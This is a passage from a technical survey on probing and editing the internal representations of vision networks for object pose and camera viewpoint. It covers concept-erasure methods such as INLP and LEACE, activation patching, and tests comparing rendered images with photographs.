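A unit's selectivity S is (A − B)/(A + B), where A is its average activity for its preferred category and B is its average activity for the others. Its invariance I is 1 minus the range of its activity across viewpoints of the preferred category, with activity scaled from 0 to 1. Networks with higher specialisation tended to do better on unseen combinations.

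That correlation does not show that transfer requires specialised units. Units score 1 in (c, p) and 0 in the one-hot code, which matches how well the two codes transfer. But units in the rotated pair score only 0.5, and its probes still transfer perfectly.

### Cameras outside the fitted range

Ding (2026), in *Beyond the Training Cameras*, carried out the most detailed test of transfer to new cameras. Each rendered scene has a red sphere and a blue sphere on a chequered floor, and a probe has to predict α, the horizontal direction from which the camera views the pair. As the camera moves, the renderer adjusts its aim and focal length so that the centres of the spheres stay at the same two pixels. The probe therefore can't use the spheres' positions in the image and has to rely on cues such as relative size, shading and shadows.

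Of the 48 scenes, 33 were for fitting, 7 for choosing settings and 8 for testing. Ding fitted the probes on views from six circular camera paths and tested them on views from four elliptical ones. A test camera was within coverage if the distance to the nearest fitting camera was less than 0.25 sphere separations, and outside coverage if that distance was at least 0.5. The fitting views covered directions all around the pair, so the cameras outside coverage had unfamiliar positions, such as a new distance or height for a given direction.

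None of the eight frozen models Ding tested is a classifier trained on class labels. DiT-XL/2 comes closest because it was trained to generate images of a requested class, but the class is its input rather than its output, and Ding ran it without requesting a class. The other models generate images from text, fill in hidden patches, match different views of an image or match images with captions. The results therefore show what such a test can reveal but are only indirect evidence about classifiers.

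Ding averaged each model's activations over a small square at the centre of each sphere. Linear readouts received both averages for a single image and predicted the sine and cosine of α. Another analysis, the shared-plane probe, worked in the opposite direction and predicted activations from α:

h̃(α) ≈ W u(α), where u(α) = (cos α, sin α)

Here h̃ is the difference between the two spheres' activations, minus its average along the camera path. W is the same for every scene, and its two columns span a plane in the model's activation space. The score is the share of the variance of h̃ in the test scenes that the formula explains. If the model encoded direction differently in each scene, a flexible enough readout might still succeed, but a single W would explain little of the variance.

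| Model | Variance explained by the shared plane | Readout error within coverage | Readout error outside coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| PixArt-α | 71% | 4.5° | 6.5° |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 87% | 6.5° | 22.3° |
| DiT-XL/2 | 68% | 4.4° | 8.3° |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 52% | 2.1° | 7.7° |
| DINO-v2 | 69% | 2.6° | 6.8° |
| MAE | 53% | 2.1° | 6.2° |
| CLIP | 54% | 2.6° | 8.0° |
| SigLIP | 41% | 3.0° | 7.5° |
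| Measured geometry, nonlinear decoder | – | 2.4° | 63.4° |

On familiar cameras, a small nonlinear network given only the measured outlines of the spheres and their shadows was as accurate as the best models. On unfamiliar cameras, its error rose to 63°, while the errors of seven of the eight models stayed at about 6° to 8°. An ordinary test on familiar cameras could not have revealed this difference. A linear decoder given only the outlines of the spheres, without the shadows, had an error of 102°, which is worse than the 90° expected from guessing.

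The comparison shows that the models' activations contain something more stable than those particular measurements, but not that the models represent an abstract angle. As Ding points out, any image cue that varies with α in the same way in every scene would also produce a shared plane. Stable Diffusion 3 has the strongest plane but the worst readout outside coverage, so a strong shared plane doesn't guarantee transfer.

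In PixArt-α, the plane appeared abruptly, explaining 42% of the variance after the fifth block of layers and 71% after the sixth. It depended on comparing the two spheres, since a plane fitted to either one alone explained only 5%.

### Other shapes and scanned objects

Ding then rendered the same views with different objects, lights, colours and floors, and fitted new readouts for each version. The table shows the new readouts' errors outside coverage.

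| Scene | PixArt-α | DINO-v2 | Measured geometry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spheres | 7° | 7° | 63° |
| Spheres, varied lighting | 8° | 7° | 68° |
| Spheres, varied colours | 12° | 6° | 63° |
| Spheres, varied floors | 40° | 17° | 63° |
| Cubes at varied angles to the pair | 10° | 32° | 79° |
| Cubes aligned with the pair | 34° | 70° | 68° |
| Cylinders | 68° | 55° | 87° |
| Shapes, colours, floor and light all varied | 59° | 34° | 77° |
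| Scanned household objects | 94° | 48° | 42° |

The failure on cylinders may come from the camera's height. Every camera outside coverage was at a height that no fitting camera with a similar α shared, and the top of a cylinder looks different from different heights. A readout that used the top as a cue to direction would therefore fail. The design can't separate the effect of height from the effect of distance to the nearest fitting camera.

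For the scanned objects, no model had a strong shared plane. Stable Diffusion 1.5 scored highest, at 14%, and PixArt-α scored about zero in the main analysis. Planes fitted to one pair of objects at a time explained about 24% of the variance in PixArt-α, and readouts fitted to one pair were accurate to about 3° within coverage. Direction could therefore be read for each pair, but the way it was encoded differed between pairs. Readouts from Stable Diffusion 1.5 and MAE still transferred fairly well to cameras outside coverage, with errors of 14° and 22° respectively.

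Part of this failure may come from the labels. Ding rotated each scanned object by a random angle, so images with the same α could show the front of one object and the back of another. A model that encoded each object's orientation relative to that object's front would have no common plane for α, even if it encoded orientation the same way for every object.

### Edits that did not turn the scene

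Ding also edited the plane in PixArt-α at the sixth block, in the parts of the image inside the two spheres. Replacing the plane's coordinates with their average raised the error of a readout at the next block from 7° to 37°. Removing six other directions with a similar amount of variance raised it only to 9°. Much of the direction information in the next block therefore passed through the plane, although the error fell back to 13° by the last block.

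These edits did not give control over the generated picture. Ding converted 16 test images into noise and used the 8 that PixArt-α could faithfully regenerate from it. While the model regenerated each image, Ding repeatedly set the plane to a direction 90° or 180° from the original. The spheres' material, the shadows and the floor texture changed, but the viewpoint never moved by more than about 7°.

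In another attempt, Ding adjusted the image at each step so that a readout's output would match a view turned by 90°. The readout could reach this target while the picture kept its original viewpoint and the spheres changed only in colour. The spheres occupied 5% of the model's internal image but received 42% of the adjustment, because the readout used only that region. The floor and background, which show the perspective, changed too little to turn the scene.

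### Other reasons for a failed transfer

When a pose probe fails on a new class, the experimenter should first check whether pose is readable in that class at all, by fitting a second probe on other objects of the same class. If the second probe also fails, the first probe's failure does not show a problem with transfer.

Another possible cause is misaligned fronts, which make the errors for the new class cluster around one angle instead of spreading around the circle. The experimenter can estimate a single correction angle from some of the new objects and apply it to the rest. If the error then drops to the level of the familiar classes, either the labels or the network's own reference frames differ by a fixed rotation, and the experimenter can tell which by looking at the 3D models.

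A new class may also shift the activations in a way that makes the probe less accurate. In the skewed code, subtracting each class's average activations raises the transferred pose probe's accuracy from 75% to 100%. In the one-hot code, accuracy stays at 50% after the same correction because the pose directions differ between classes. The correction requires no pose labels, but every class must have the same mix of poses.

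With too few classes, a probe can't learn which differences between objects to ignore. Fitting it on two, four, six and nine classes, with the same total number of images each time, shows whether the error on a new class is still falling as classes are added. If it is, the experiment needs more classes before it can show that the layer is entangled.

An overfitted probe will usually do badly on new objects of familiar classes as well. Ding found a case in which more data reduced overfitting but did little for transfer to new camera paths. With shapes, colours, floors and lights all varied, increasing the number of fitting scenes from 33 to 132 cut PixArt-α's error from 21° to 11° on familiar camera paths, but only from 36° to 32° on elliptical ones. The extra scenes used the same circular camera paths, so they gave the probe no new camera positions to learn from.

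## Testing whether the network uses what it encodes

A pose probe can work on every new class and camera even if later layers don't use pose information. To test whether they use it, the experimenter has to change that information inside the network and see whether the class scores change.

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, ran this kind of test on BERT, a language model that predicts words. A linear probe on BERT's final activations correctly classified whether a word begins a phrase 85.1% of the time, compared with 59.3% for always guessing the more common answer. Removing that information slightly raised word prediction accuracy, from 94.0% to 94.2%. Across six grammatical properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much removing the property hurt word prediction, although six properties are too few to rule out a moderate correlation.

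A decision can also depend on pose information that a linear probe misses. Suppose a layer has two units. One outputs q, the product of c and p, which equals the class when the object faces right and its opposite when the object faces left. The other outputs 0 when the object faces right and either +1 or −1, depending on the lighting, when it faces left. Each unit has the same average output for both poses, so a least-squares probe for pose gives both units zero weight. Later layers need the pose to recover the class from q, and they can get it from the absolute value of the second unit's output.

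### The intervention

For one layer of a frozen classifier, the test has six steps:

1. Record the class accuracy at each pose on the test objects.
2. Use the fitting images to find the directions that encode pose.
3. In every test image's activations, erase the pose or move it to the value for another pose.
4. If the edit was an erasure, fit a new pose probe to the edited activations and check that it does no better than guessing.
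5. Run the remaining layers on the edited activations and record the class accuracy at each pose again.
6. Repeat steps 3 and 5 with other directions, chosen at random or matched for variance.

The edit has to cover everything the next layer receives, including every position in a convolutional layer and every token in a transformer. In a network such as ResNet-50, each class score is a weighted sum of the penultimate layer's activations, so the experimenter can calculate each pose direction's contribution to each score from the weights.

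Step 6 is necessary because almost any large edit does some damage. Elazar and colleagues compared each removal with removing the same number of random directions. BERT's original accuracy was about 94%.

| Property removed | Directions removed | Accuracy after removal | Accuracy after removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word's grammatical role | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
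| Start of a phrase | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |

Part of speech clearly matters to word prediction. The evidence for grammatical role is much weaker, because removing 738 random directions hurt prediction nearly as much as removing grammatical role did.

Erasing random directions can also be too weak a control, because it may remove much less variance than erasing the pose directions. In a layer of 1,000 dimensions, two random directions contain 0.2% of the variance on average, while the two pose directions might contain 5%. The experimenter should therefore also erase directions that are at right angles to the pose directions and contain as much variance. These should come from variation within classes, because removing class directions would make pose look unimportant by comparison.

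As a further control, Elazar and colleagues gave the removed property back as an extra input and retrained the layer that follows. If accuracy recovers, the missing property can explain the earlier drop. For pose, the extra inputs would be the sine and cosine of the object's true angle.

### Two methods of erasure

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP). It fits a linear probe with weights W and multiplies the activations by

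N = I − Wᵀ(WWᵀ)⁻¹W

This removes everything the probe uses, since WN = 0. For orientation, W has one row for the sine and one for the cosine. Other directions may still predict the pose, so INLP fits a new probe to the edited activations, removes its directions too, and repeats until a new probe does no better than chance. After k rounds, the edited activations are Nₖ…N₂N₁h.

*LEACE* (2023) proved that linear classifiers can do no better than a constant guess exactly when every category has the same average activations. This is equivalent to zero covariance between the activations and the labels, a condition that also works for least-squares probes of continuous labels such as sine and cosine. The paper's method, least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), reaches zero covariance with the smallest possible mean squared change to the activations:

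r(h) = h − Q⁺PQ(h − μ), where P = (QC)(QC)⁺

Here μ is the average activation and C holds the covariances between the units and the pose labels. The matrix Q whitens the activations, which means that it makes them uncorrelated and equally variable in every direction. P picks out the whitened directions that covary with pose, and Q⁺ undoes the whitening. (The sign ⁺ marks the pseudoinverse, a generalised inverse.)

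When the labels are sin θ and cos θ, LEACE removes at most two directions. It may leave sin 2θ and cos 2θ readable, so the experimenter should add them to the labels.

The skewed toy code (c+p, p) shows how much the choice of method matters. Suppose the next layer computes the class by subtracting the second unit from the first.

| Edit | Code that remains | Accuracy of the class readout |
|---|---|---|
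| None | (c+p, p) | 100% |
| LEACE | (c, 0) | 100% |
| INLP, one round | (c+p, 0) | 75% |
| INLP, two rounds | (0, 0) | 50% |

INLP's first probe uses only the second unit, so the first round deletes that unit and leaves c + p in the first unit. Pose is still partly readable from c + p, so the second round deletes the first unit too, which removes the class. LEACE subtracts the pose from both units and keeps the class intact.

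The methods also give different results on real networks. In a test of part of speech in BERT, 20 rounds of INLP removed 360 dimensions without fully erasing the property, while LEACE erased it by removing 17. INLP did the most damage at layer 6 and LEACE at layer 11, so they point to different layers as the place where BERT uses part of speech. LEACE's result is more credible because its edit is smaller. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) likewise found that a single well-chosen projection hid gender in word representations about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and disturbed the remaining space less.

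### What erasure can remove by accident or leave behind

If class and pose are correlated in the images, erasing one damages the other. In the unbalanced set of mostly left-facing cars and right-facing planes, the toy code c covaries with pose, so LEACE deletes the code's only unit. Class accuracy falls to chance, as though the decision had depended entirely on pose. With balanced images, LEACE leaves the same code unchanged. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) discusses SPLINCE, a variant that preserves the covariance between activations and class labels, but balancing the rendered images is simpler.

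Erasure over the whole dataset can also leave pose readable within each class. After LEACE removes pose from the one-hot code, a probe fitted on cars alone can still distinguish their two poses perfectly. Ravfogel and colleagues addressed this by fitting each round's probe on examples from a single, randomly chosen class, which tends to make the property unreadable within every class.

Neither method removes information that only a nonlinear probe can read. In one experiment, INLP reduced a linear classifier's accuracy in distinguishing male-biased and female-biased words from 100% to 49.3%, but a small neural network still reached 85.0%. *Shielded Representations* (2023) proposes using the gradients of a nonlinear probe to erase such information. *LEACE* conjectures that no practical edit can prevent every nonlinear probe from reading the information without destroying other information,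 unless one knows in detail how the data were generated.

Later layers may make leftover nonlinear information linear again. *LEACE* therefore also describes concept scrubbing, which erases the property at each layer in order, fitting each edit to the activations changed by earlier edits. Scrubbing part of speech from the language model LLaMA 7B raised its prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while erasing random directions left it at 0.69. Scrubbing with an older method, SAL, raised the error to 3.24, which would have greatly exaggerated the property's importance.

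### Moving the pose instead of erasing it

To move the pose, the experimenter copies its value from another image, which researchers call activation patching. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give a general formula:

h′ = A⁻¹((I − D)A h + D A h_source)

The matrix A converts the activations into coordinates, and D selects the ones that encode the pose. The other coordinates come from the original image.

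An experimenter who chooses the wrong A can change the class by mistake. In the skewed code, a plane facing left is at (0, −1). Replacing the second unit with its value for an object facing right gives (0, 1), which is the code for a car facing right. The correct A converts the two units into c and p before the exchange, which gives (2, 1), a plane facing right. *MidSteer* (2026) derives a related edit that reverses the covariance with a two-valued property instead of setting it to zero. Applied to pose, this edit would exchange left and right in every image.

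### Interpreting a change in class accuracy

Suppose the experimenter has edited the pose and compared the loss of accuracy with the loss from the matched edits.

| Class accuracy after the pose edit | Most direct interpretation | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | The decision doesn't need this pose information | Pose survives in nonlinear form, or the edit did the network's correction for it |
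| Lower at all poses | Class and pose share directions, or the decision needs pose everywhere | Class and pose are correlated in the images, or the activations are unfamiliar |
| Lower only at unusual poses | Later layers use pose to correct for unusual views | Unusual views were already near the class boundary |
| Higher | Pose was interfering with the decision | Chance |

In the skewed code, the next layer uses the second unit to cancel the pose in the first. LEACE removes the pose from both units, which makes this correction unnecessary, so class accuracy stays at 100% even though the network was using its pose signal. One round of INLP reveals this use because it deletes the signal in the second unit but leaves the pose in the first.

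Setting the encoded pose to the same value for every image is a good way to look for corrections. Suppose a layer outputs (q, p), where p is −1 for objects facing left and 1 for objects facing right, and later layers multiply q by p to get the class. If the experimenter sets p to −1 for every image, objects facing left keep the correct class and objects facing right get the wrong one. If facing left were the usual pose, accuracy would fall only for objects in the unusual pose.

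A loss of accuracy at unusual poses is weaker evidence when the classifier was already unsure about those images. Suppose a pose edit lowers accuracy from 90% to 89% at usual poses and from 60% to 40% at unusual ones. If a matched edit lowers accuracy at unusual poses to 57%, then 17 of the 20 points lost are specific to pose. If the matched edit lowers it to 42%, almost any disturbance would have had the same effect.

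Even a clear loss or change doesn't show that the network uses the information well. In *Probing Spatial State Representations in Visual Foundation Models*, Yin, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained predictors to choose a movement towards a goal from frozen activations. Changing the goal turned the predicted movements by 30° to 46°, but supplying the correct goal did not reliably bring the observer closer to it.

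### Activations the network never meets

An edit can affect the predicted class simply because it produces activations that no image would. Suppose a layer encodes orientation as the point (cos θ, sin θ) on a circle. Erasing the orientation moves every image to the centre of the circle, which doesn't correspond to any angle. Copying both coordinates from another image keeps the point on the circle, but copying only one can move it off.

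Grant and colleagues proved that if a class's activations fill a disc of radius r, combining one coordinate from one image with the other coordinate from a second image can produce a point outside the disc, at a distance of √2 r from its centre. They extended the proof to nearly all shapes other than boxes aligned with the axes. In tests of three common editing methods, the edited activations also differed measurably from natural ones.

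A difference between edited and natural activations is harmless if the next layer gives the new directions zero weight. But if it activates a pathway that natural images leave inactive, the output may change in the expected way for an unrelated reason. Grant and colleagues reduced this problem by adding a penalty that keeps edited activations close to natural ones. They stress that whether a difference matters depends on the claim the experiment is meant to support.

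Rendered images allow a more direct check. After editing the network's activations to change a car's encoded pose, the experimenter can render the same car at the new angle and compare the activations that image produces with the edited ones. If the two differ much more than activations for the same pose under different lighting, the edit has not reproduced the effect of turning the car.

### Depth and boundaries in a vision transformer

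Sanghavi combined probing with edits in ViT-B/16, a vision transformer trained to sort photographs into about 21,000 classes. One linear probe predicted the distance to each patch, and a second predicted whether the patch contained a boundary that most human annotators had marked. The boundary probe was scored by average precision, which is about 0.34 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

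| Layer | Boundary score | Depth error | Depth error without the probe's direction | Depth error without a random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.456 | 1.13 m | 2.85 m | 1.23 m |
| 5 | 0.833 | 0.88 m | 2.29 m | 0.87 m |
| 6 | 0.832 | 0.88 m | 1.31 m | 0.89 m |
| 8 | 0.803 | 0.88 m | 1.60 m | 0.87 m |
| 12 | 0.617 | 0.99 m | 2.33 m | 0.99 m |

Sanghavi concluded that boundaries are easiest to read at layers 5 and 6 and depth at layer 8, and that both collapse at layer 12. The peak for depth is less distinct than this suggests, because layers 5 and 8 have the same error to the nearest millimetre. "Collapse" also describes boundaries better than depth, because at layer 12 the boundary score is close to the untrained network's 0.593, but the depth error is still below the untrained network's 1.09 m.

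The edit removed the direction ŵ that the depth probe reads:

h′ = h − (h · ŵ)ŵ

According to Sanghavi, this raised the depth error by up to 165%, while removing a random direction changed it by less than 1%. At some layers, however, removing a random direction raised the error by more than 1%: about 9% at layer 0 and 2% at layer 6.

This contrast is weak evidence about how the network represents depth. Once the edit has removed ŵ, the probe's weighted sum is zero for every patch, so the probe predicts the same constant depth everywhere. The same would happen to any linear probe whose own direction was removed. A random direction in 768 dimensions hardly overlaps with ŵ, so removing one usually leaves the probe almost unaffected. Sanghavi interprets the smaller increase at layer 6 as a sign that depth is spread over several directions there, but the increase depends on how far the probe's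 constant is from the true depths. To learn whether other directions encode depth, one would have to fit a new probe after the edit, as INLP does.

The experiment also does not measure damage to classification. Sanghavi acknowledges that it shows the direction matters to the probe, and that a claim about the classifier would require measuring the class scores. Similarly, Ding's edits to the viewing-direction plane in PixArt-α disrupted a readout without turning the generated scene.

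Sanghavi also took 20 pairs of photographs with very different depths, copied the component along ŵ from one photograph to the other, and ran the later layers. After an edit at layer 8, 76% of the effect on the depth probe remained at layer 9 and 18% at layer 12. After an edit at layer 1, only 12% remained at layer 2. Sanghavi suggests that each layer partly recalculates depth from the other dimensions. However, the probes at different layers read different directions, so the measured effect could shrink even if a skip connection carried the edit forward unchanged. Repeating the edits and recording the class scores would show whether depth affects the classification.

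### How classifiers handle unusual poses

Behavioural tests check only whether a classifier still names an object correctly when its pose is unusual. In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) tested Inception-v3, a convolutional classifier, on 3D models of 30 objects such as school buses and traffic lights. Inception-v3 was right 83% of the time on 36 ordinary views of each object, covering a full turn about the vertical axis. At random rotations and positions, its median accuracy was 3%.

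That figure overstates the effect of rotation, because some of the random positions were so distant that the object looked tiny, and the correct answers came mostly from closer views. But Alcorn and colleagues also found that turning an object only 8° to 10° from a correctly classified pose could cause an error. Training on the difficult poses of the 30 objects did not help much with new objects of the same classes. Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training*, later reported substantial improvements from training on a more varied set of difficult viewpoints.

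Larger training sets also helped. *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* (Abbas and Deny, 2022) tested 38 classifiers on rendered objects and found that unusual orientations lowered accuracy by 29.5% on average. The best network, trained on about 300 million images, lost 14.5%. *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (Ollikka and Abbas, 2024) found that people did well on such images, while the classifiers and vision-language models, except Gemini 1.5, did not. People did as badly as the networks when they saw each image only briefly, which suggests that recognising unusual poses takes additional processing. Newer models have since replaced the vision-language models it tested, so the results may not describe current systems.

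More recent work shows that orientation still causes problems, but not how much it affects the latest classifiers. *Which Way Is Up?* (2026) tested models that reconstruct camera positions from several photographs, a task in which pose is the output rather than something to ignore. Turning three of twelve photographs sideways lowered Depth Anything 3's accuracy by 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1, but VGGT-Ω's by only 0.03.

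Dinh and Deny (2026) built a small classifier that uses pose explicitly in *Latent Equivariant Operators for Robust Object Recognition*. They trained it on handwritten digits rotated by up to 72° either way. A fixed or learned matrix represents a 36° turn in the network's activations, so applying its inverse repeatedly undoes larger turns. For a new image, the network tries every number of turns, chooses the one that brings the activations closest to those of stored upright digits, and classifies the result. Accuracy stayed nearly constant over the full circle, whereas the same network without the matrix quickly lost accuracy outside the trained range. Equivariance can make a network more robust when the network is designed to use it, at least for flat digits. Dinh and Deny don't know how many layers the method would need for rotations in depth.

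### Whether separation predicts robustness

The closest evidence comes from Madan and colleagues, whose specialisation score tended to be higher in networks that did better on unseen combinations of category and viewpoint. However, training on more combinations may have raised both specialisation and accuracy, without the first causing the second. The networks were also trained on viewpoint labels and had seen every viewpoint with other categories, so the result is weak evidence about how an ordinary classifier would handle an upside-down bus. Lindsey and Issa's factorisation score predicted resemblance to the brain rather than accuracy on unseen combinations.

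A direct test would use a large collection of classifiers, such as the 38 that Abbas and Deny compared. The experimenter would calculate each classifier's interaction shares, factorisation and transfer error on ordinary poses, then use different objects to measure how much accuracy it loses at unusual poses. Calculating the scores at the unusual poses would make the test partly circular, because a class readout that fails to transfer to those poses is already a recognition failure.

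With 38 independent networks, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.32 to be significant at the 5% level. Many classifiers share architectures or training images, so the real threshold would be higher. The analysis should also control for ordinary accuracy and training set size, since a larger training set could improve both separation and robustness. If a score still predicted the loss at unusual poses, the next step would be to train networks to raise that score and see whether the loss shrinks.

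## Whether results from rendered images hold for photographs

The tests so far rely mainly on rendered images, but most classifiers in use were trained on photographs, which have worn surfaces, clutter, partly hidden objects and camera noise that renders usually lack. A classifier may therefore process renders differently from photographs. If a probe can't recover pose from its activations on renders, the cause may be the images rather than the network.

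### What a renderer leaves out

The size of the gap between rendered images and photographs depends on the renderer. *VoLo* (2026), a study of robot manipulation, applied object detectors trained almost entirely on photographs to scenes from two kinds of simulator. The detectors worked on scenes from a path tracer, which simulates how light travels around a room. In scenes with simpler shading, one detector often missed mugs and plates or mislabeled them. *VoLo* gives no error rates, but the same failures occurred in two other benchmarks that use the simpler renderer, which suggests that the 3D models were not the cause. Path tracing doesn't close the gap completely. *Toward Visually Realistic Simulation* (2026) says that copying real materials and lighting perfectly is unfeasible, and singles out highlights and shadows as details that affect robot-control models.

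Pepik, Benenson and colleagues (2015), in *What is Holding Back Convnets for Detection?*, trained detectors on different kinds of image and tested them all on photographs to measure how much missing detail in the training images reduces performance. They scored the detectors by mean average precision.

| Training images | Score on photographs |
|---|---|
| Outlines of 3D models on white | 21.8% |
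| Shaded models without surface textures | 23.5% |
| Models with textures and backgrounds from photographs | 38.4% |
| Photographs | 47.6% |

Making only one part of a rendered image more realistic can reduce a detector's performance. Peng and colleagues trained detectors on rendered images, using a version of AlexNet tuned on photographs of the same categories. Plain grey objects on white backgrounds worked about as well as textured objects on photographic backgrounds, but grey objects on photographic backgrounds scored 6 to 9 points lower. The researchers suggest grey objects may not stand out enough from such backgrounds. A test set that uses background photographs therefore needs 3D models with realistic textures.

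### Checking class accuracy and activations

The quickest check is to test whether the classifier still identifies objects correctly in rendered images. *PUG* reports the accuracy of several classifiers on ImageNet photographs and on its own near-photographic renders, in which one variable changes at a time.

| Classifier | Photographs | Renders, object turned | Renders, size changed | Renders, background changed | Renders, light changed |
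|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 81.5% | 38.0% | 35.7% | 29.5% | 13.6% |
| ViT, large | 85.8% | 52.4% | 46.4% | 34.6% | 8.9% |
| Swin | 83.6% | 56.9% | 52.9% | 42.0% | 19.1% |

These losses combine the effect of rendering with the effect of the changed variable. To separate them, the experimenter needs to measure accuracy on renders with an ordinary pose, size, background and light. Inception-v3 recognised most of the ordinary views that Alcorn and colleagues rendered, so rendering alone doesn't always make a classifier fail. *PUG* found no statistically significant relationship between accuracy on photographs and accuracy on renders, so the first is a poor guide to the second.

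If accuracy is low, it is safer to keep or drop whole objects, based on how accurately the classifier names them in ordinary views, than to filter individual images. Keeping only the images it names correctly would make pose depend on class again if, for example, it recognised cars from every side but planes only from the side.

A classifier can also give the right answer while its layers respond abnormally. To check for this, the experimenter can compare the activations for renders with those for photographs of the same classes:

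1. Apply principal component analysis to the activations for half of the photographs, and keep the directions that explain 95% of their variance.
2. For every render and every remaining photograph, calculate how much of its squared distance from the photographs' average lies outside those directions.
3. Compare the two groups.

In symbols, the share outside is

outside(h) = ‖(I − UUᵀ)(h − m)‖² / ‖h − m‖²

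where m is the average activation for the first half of the photographs and the columns of U are the directions kept. If the remaining photographs average 8% and the renders 40%, the renders are producing patterns of activity that photographs rarely produce.

Training a classifier to distinguish renders from photographs is less informative than using a linear probe for pose, because the classifier will succeed even if every render differs from a photograph by the same small shift. Such a shift moves the probe's predictions by a constant, which the experimenter can correct by subtracting each group's average. A change in the directions that encode pose is more serious, and only a probe can detect it.

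Examining individual units can also show what a render lacks. Peng and colleagues looked for the image regions that most strongly activated two units in AlexNet's POOL5 layer. One unit responded to television screens both in photographs and in renders without texture or background. The other responded to white animals on green backgrounds. It still responded to rendered sheep on white backgrounds if the sheep had a realistic texture, but not if they were plain grey.

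### Scoring the probe on photographs

The most direct check is to fit one pose probe on renders and another on photographs, then test both on new photographs with known pose. If both work, the layer encodes pose in much the same way for both kinds of image. If only the probe fitted on photographs works, the layer encodes pose differently in photographs than in renders. If neither works, pose may be unreadable in photographs, or the pose labels may be too inaccurate.

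*ImageNet3D* (Ma, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) provides photographs for such a test. Thirty annotators recorded the pose and location of more than 86,000 objects in 200 categories, using 3D models with aligned fronts. These labels are less exact than a renderer's, and the researchers excluded 11 categories from their experiments because the annotations needed correction.

They fitted linear probes to frozen networks and counted a prediction as correct if the rotation was off by less than 30°. The networks in the table are vision transformers of about the same size.

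| Network | Training | All categories | Vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT III | Class labels | 36.6% | 35.0% |
| CLIP | Matching images with captions | 39.7% | 39.8% |
| DINO | Matching views of one image | 42.0% | 45.3% |
| MAE | Filling in hidden patches | 46.6% | 58.4% |
| DINO-v2 | Extended form of DINO's training | 56.3% | 74.7% |

If rotations were spread evenly over all possible orientations, a fixed guess would be correct less than 1% of the time. But photographs favour certain views, and some pose labels depend on class by convention. For example, Ma and colleagues labelled every bottle as facing forward because its rotation about its axis is invisible. A layer that encodes only class could therefore score well above 1%. The 36.6% score doesn't show how much pose information DeiT III encodes, because there is no baseline accuracy for guessing each category's most common pose.

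Holding out categories reduces this problem. Ma and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 to predict pose for 63 categories and tested it on the other 137, where it was correct 37.1% of the time. A ResNet-50 trained on those 137 categories was correct 53.6% of the time. So some of what a network learns about pose in photographs transfers to new classes, at least when it is trained with pose labels.

### PoseBench

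*PoseBench* compares renders and photographs of the same objects. Yeasmin and colleagues tested 31 trained vision transformers on 125 objects, each with 162 rendered views at known rotations. They used either one of these renders or one of 20,042 photographs as a query, and ranked the object's rendered views by similarity to it, leaving out the query itself if it was a render. If similarity depends on pose, the highest-ranked views should show the object at nearly the same rotation as in the query.

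The similarity measure uses one token per image patch and needs no trained probe:

1. Discard the patches outside the object's outline, and scale each remaining token to length 1.
2. For each query token, find the highest dot product with any token of the rendered view.
3. Drop the values below 0.5 and average the rest.

If three patches have best matches of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, the similarity is 0.8. (One equation in the paper takes the maximum, which would be 0.9, but the text describes an average.)

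A view's relevance is 1 − d/180°, where d is its angular distance from the query's true rotation, corrected for symmetry. The main score sums the relevance of the five highest-ranked views, each divided by log₂(i + 1), where i is the view's position in the ranking, and then divides that sum by its highest possible value. A perfect ranking scores 1. A random ranking scores above 0 because, when rotations are spread evenly, a random view has an average relevance of 0.30, or 0.5 for an object that looks the same after any turn about its axis.

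The average score was 0.927 for renders and 0.641 for photographs. Among the five highest-ranked views, the share that was more than 90° from the correct rotation rose from 6% for renders to 43% for photographs. These figures include a refinement that blends each view's similarity with that of its neighbours in pose, which raised the main score by only 0.015 for renders and 0.010 for photographs.

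The next table gives the scores at the last layer for five of the ten families of networks.

| Family | Training | Renders | Photographs | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-v2 | Matching views of one image | 0.932 | 0.736 | 21.0% |
| MAE | Filling in hidden patches | 0.925 | 0.713 | 23.0% |
| CLIP | Matching images with captions | 0.904 | 0.634 | 29.8% |
| Original ViT | Class labels | 0.841 | 0.571 | 32.1% |
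| DeiT III | Class labels | 0.879 | 0.524 | 40.4% |

The two families trained on class labels, the original ViT and DeiT III, had the lowest scores of the ten on photographs. The original ViT also scored lowest on renders and was among the families that lost most when other things hid much of the object. DeiT III stayed between 0.53 and 0.57 as more of the object was hidden, but Yeasmin and colleagues attribute this to its low score even for fully visible objects. With so many symmetric objects in the benchmark, such a score may not be far above chance. Testing an untrained network would have helped to show whether it is, but the 31 networks did not include one.

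Class labels may not have caused the low scores, because the families also differ in their training images and procedures. The comparison uses the last layer, where earlier studies often found that classifiers had lost some pose information, so the classifiers' middle layers may score higher.

The best layer also depended on the kind of image. Yeasmin and colleagues tested four depths, at about 20%, 45%, 70% and 100% of the network. Of the 31 networks, 22 did best at 45% on renders, while 18 did best at 70% or 100% on photographs. The researchers suggest that middle layers encode pose most precisely, while deeper layers are less affected by changes in appearance. The evidence that deeper layers work best for photographs is weaker, since the other 13 networks did best at 20% or 45%.

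Another explanation for the shift is that *PoseBench* always compares a photograph with renders, so a layer scores well only if it represents the two kinds of image similarly. A middle layer could encode pose clearly in photographs and still score badly because it also encodes their lighting and texture. Ranking photographs against other photographs would show whether the best layer for pose really changes. The difference between photographs and renders is probably not the whole explanation for DeiT III, which also had the lowest accuracy of the six networks that Ma and colleagues tested with probes fitted on photographs.

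### Early evidence from photographs

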